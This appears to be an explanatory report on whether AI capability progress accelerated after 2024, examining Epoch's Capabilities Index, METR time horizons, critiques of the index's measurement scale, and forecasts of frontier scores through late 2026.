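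METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and warned that these are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Earlier that month, METR had also reported a separate, more recent speed-up at Anthropic, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at about 1.9 times since October 2025.

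### Tasks without an automatic check

In the November results, models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure how good the models are at such work, but weak models can still be improving quickly. To find out whether progress on judgement sped up in 2024, METR would need comparable scores for older models.

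Epoch similarly warns that the three measures that sped up in its April study draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where developers have deliberately tried to improve their models. A computer can check a proof's final answer or run a program against tests, so a developer can reward correct work automatically millions of times during reinforcement learning. Choosing a research direction well is much harder to reward this way, because success may take months to show and experts may disagree about it. METR's older tasks have the same limitation, since METR chose tasks that a program could score against clear criteria. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

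Epoch concludes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few of them cover a wide enough range of models to show a change in pace.

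## Whether index points measure real progress and can support forecasts

Epoch's claim that progress nearly doubled in speed holds only if an index point represents the same amount of progress above and below a score of about 129, where Epoch's two fitted lines meet. Statisticians call a scale with equal units throughout, such as degrees Celsius, an interval scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the index isn't an interval scale, and suspects that a shared measurement flaw produced the 2024 speed-up in both the index and METR's time horizon.

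### What fixes the size of a point

Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably more capable, but objects to using the difference between scores to measure how much more capable it is. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better.

If each index point above 129 counted as only 0.54 of a point, every model would keep its rank, but the fast line would flatten to about 8.3 points a year and the speed-up would disappear. Epoch can reject this new scale only because of the S-shaped curve in its formula, which assumes that going from 20% to 50% on any benchmark takes as many points as going from 50% to 80%. On the new scale, for a benchmark with a difficulty of 129 and a slope of 0.1, a model would need to gain 13.9 points for the first step but only about 7.5 for the second.

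The exact choice of curve matters little. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The assumption that all benchmarks share one curve shape is much more doubtful. With the S-curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as about the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%, whether the benchmark tests science questions, abstract puzzles or programming. Lewis sees no reason why this should be so. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

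Examiners face this problem when they join tests for different school years into one scale. Children's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age, depending on which method the examiners choose. This happens even though examiners have far better data, often hundreds of questions that thousands of pupils have answered, while the index has roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

Epoch AI's scores don't match people's impressions very well, though they should if equal gains are equally impressive, as Epoch AI holds. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people found the later step less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made GPT-5 less surprising, or that there was too little data on older models. Lewis thinks the estimated gaps were always too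 unreliable to need an explanation.

### How new tests could imitate a speed-up

Researchers design benchmarks to measure differences among existing models and those they expect soon. Around 2024 they released many new ones, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models do best. Lewis argues that this may have skewed the index towards the skills that were improving fastest.

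Suppose models steadily gain 6 points a year in knowledge and 16 in reasoning. Tests that weight knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% would show a gain of 8 points a year. If researchers then switched to tests with the opposite weights, the measured gain would rise to 14 points a year, even though neither skill was improving any faster.

Lewis looked for signs of this in Epoch's data and found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Steeper slopes alone don't distort the index, because it estimates each benchmark's slope and adjusts for it. But they do show that the benchmarks changed at about the time of the speed-up. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and suggests another possible explanation. Most of the results come from recent models, which score near the ceiling on much easier tests and near the floor on much harder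 ones, and slopes are difficult to estimate from such scores.

METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many such actions in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that is right 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time. Steady improvement in per-step reliability would therefore raise scores faster on the long tasks than on the short ones. According to Lewis, the leading models' scores on METR's tasks began to rise faster once they passed about 25%, which is where the single-action tasks run out.

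Because METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its estimate by about 25%. Perfect results on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it drops below 50% success at a shorter task length.

A stretch of unusually easy tasks would give only a temporary burst of growth, but this join could make growth look faster for as long as the frontier stays among the long tasks. The time horizon's continued fast growth therefore doesn't refute Lewis. The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is a better reply, because a change of tests over the years can't explain a gap between two models released less than a month apart. Tests that favour reasoning may still exaggerate that gap.

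### Tests that could settle it

In the discussion of the post, a reader asked Lewis what evidence would count against the argument and proposed three ways to recalculate the index: using other common curve shapes, scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.

Lewis guessed that the speed-up would still appear with a different curve and would shrink only mildly with older benchmarks. Lewis thought this result would not prove the speed-up real, but that its disappearance would be strong evidence against it. If the guess is right, the arrival of new benchmarks explains only a small part of the measured change. The objection to the size of a point would remain, because all these versions still assume the same curve shape for every benchmark.

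Lewis also suggested using simulated data to test how much the curves would have to differ to create a false speed-up. This looks like the most useful of the proposed tests. If slight differences were enough, the ratio of 1.85 would mean very little. The ratio would deserve more trust if a false speed-up required differences much larger than any visible in real benchmarks.

### More than one kind of ability

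Lewis's argument about the choice of tests matters only if different abilities improve at different rates, and there is good evidence that abilities are at least partly separate. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names its second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from those of their rivals. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software engineering.

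The version of the index with four scores per model was much better than a one-score version at predicting results held back from the fit. The comparison put the single score at a disadvantage, because the data included human test-takers and puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. But the four-score version had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the researchers assumed that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap. That assumption makes the four-score version a poor tool for finding out whether progress sped up.

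One of its four abilities consists mainly of answering older kinds of question. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024, so we can't tell from them whether newer models improved faster. Most of the models tested had already scored around 90%, so later results would have had little room to improve.

### Converting points into time horizons

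When Epoch AI launched the index, it equated 5 points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, a more concrete measure. By that rule, the time horizon should have doubled every 7.2 months when the index was rising by 8.3 points a year, and every 3.9 months once it was rising by 15.5 points a year. That would be a speedup of nearly 90%, but Epoch AI measured a speedup of only 40% in the time horizon.

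| Period and source of the doubling time | Index points a year | Measured doubling time | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up, METR's original estimate | 8.3 | 7 months | 4.8 |
| After it, with Epoch's 40% speed-up | 15.5 | 5 months | 6.5 |
| After it, with METR's newer estimate | 15.5 | about 4 months | 5.2 |

The number of index points per doubling of METR's time horizon rose by about a third on Epoch's own figures, but stayed nearly constant with METR's newer doubling time. The two trends are too uncertain to say which result is right.

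The rule holds much less closely for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the index, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is about twice as long as GPT-5's.

The same history of AI progress looks gradual in index points and explosive in hours of work. Lewis argues against treating the time horizon as the amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If horizon equaled capability, that 426-minute gain would mean one version update added more capability than the whole history of AI before it. Lewis suspects that the horizon grows exponentially mostly because people need many times longer for a task when it gets somewhat harder for them.

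### The forecast for late 2026

An index with doubtful units can still be useful if its trend predicts later scores. Epoch's trend could be tested by November 2026, nearly a year after the original analysis. Gemini 3 Pro had set the record of 154.0 on 18 November 2025. Adding a year's progress at the rate from before the break gives about 162 for early November 2026. The average rate over the whole period, 10.9 points a year, gives about 165, and the faster rate after the break gives 169. Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. All three forecasts were too low, but the one based on the faster rate was the closest, missing by about five points, compared with about nine for the whole-period average.

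Epoch AI's September trend for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, did about as well. The trend line reaches about 168 on Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The model scored six points above the line, at the top of the interval, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

Part of that surprise may come from changes in the index. Epoch switched to the Bayesian method after the forecast was made but before Fable 5.2 was scored. The switch moved scores by about one point on average, which is too little to explain a six-point gap but enough to decide whether Fable 5.2 falls inside the interval. New benchmark results can change a score by more. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166, close to the September line, and had risen to 169 by 11 November. If the scores of leading models had generally risen by that much since September, half of Fable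 5.2's lead over the trend would disappear.

Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

### A lasting change or a one-time gain

If a new training method caused the speed-up, the faster pace may end once developers have used up the method's easy gains. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared in the index by November 2026. This is evidence against an early end to the faster pace, but the slowdown could still come in 2027.

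The opposite view is that progress will keep speeding up because AI systems increasingly do AI research, so each generation helps build the next one sooner. At first, this would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend. If the pace started at 15 points a year and grew by a quarter each year, the extra gain would be about 2 points after one year and 8 after two. The September interval already extends six points above its line, so a single record would not stand out from the steady trend until well over a year had passed.

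Developers can see somewhat further ahead because they test models before release. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which combines public benchmarks with the company's internal ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic introduced this version in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The index lets Anthropic compare models that were not all run on the same tests and see which tests have become too easy.

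On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that it refers to an internal model that scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. That 6.9-point gap is about the same as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In a reply, Aaron Staley calculated that at the pace between those two releases, scores would have reached about 185 by mid-November, so the internal model was roughly on trend. Its score therefore adds little to the case that progress is compounding.

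Fable 5.2 scores 179 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch's. If companies or governments ever tie rules to such scores, they could not simply apply a threshold set on one index to the other.

### What the index can say about timelines

The finding gives forecasters a good reason to put more weight on progress since 2024 than on the average of the whole record. But forecasting when AI will reach some level requires a target score as well as a rate of progress, and Epoch has not defined any index score as human-level or transformative AI. If the target were 200, the frontier would rise from 174 to that score in about three years at the old pace and about 20 months at the new one. Nobody knows whether the right target is 200 or 250, and at 15.5 points a year the higher target adds more than three years to the forecast.

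Some forecasters use a threshold on METR's scale, such as a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. The 5-point rule could in principle convert this threshold into an index score. Claude Opus 4.6 has an index score of 155 and an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It would need 3.8 more doublings, or 19 points, to reach the threshold, which puts the threshold at 174, the score of Fable 5.2. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the threshold could be anywhere from 162 to 180. That range covers more than a year of progress, even if the rule is exactly right.

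The four-score version of the index places groups of people on the same scales as the models. If recent trends continue, it projects that AI will match experts at abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the very best people by mid-2028. Models have already passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. The projected dates are fragile because they depend on exactly where the human groups fall on the scales. In four of the ten runs, the groups were placed slightly differently, which moved the forecasts by anything from months to years.

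Even a reliable date for when AI will match experts on benchmarks would not establish when it can do their jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks.

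Lewis considers economic measures the least bad guide to how much AI matters, because revenue and employment are worth knowing about in themselves. But these measures don't closely follow capability scores. As the leading time horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR first found that AI made software engineers about 20% less productive, then found, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% more productive.
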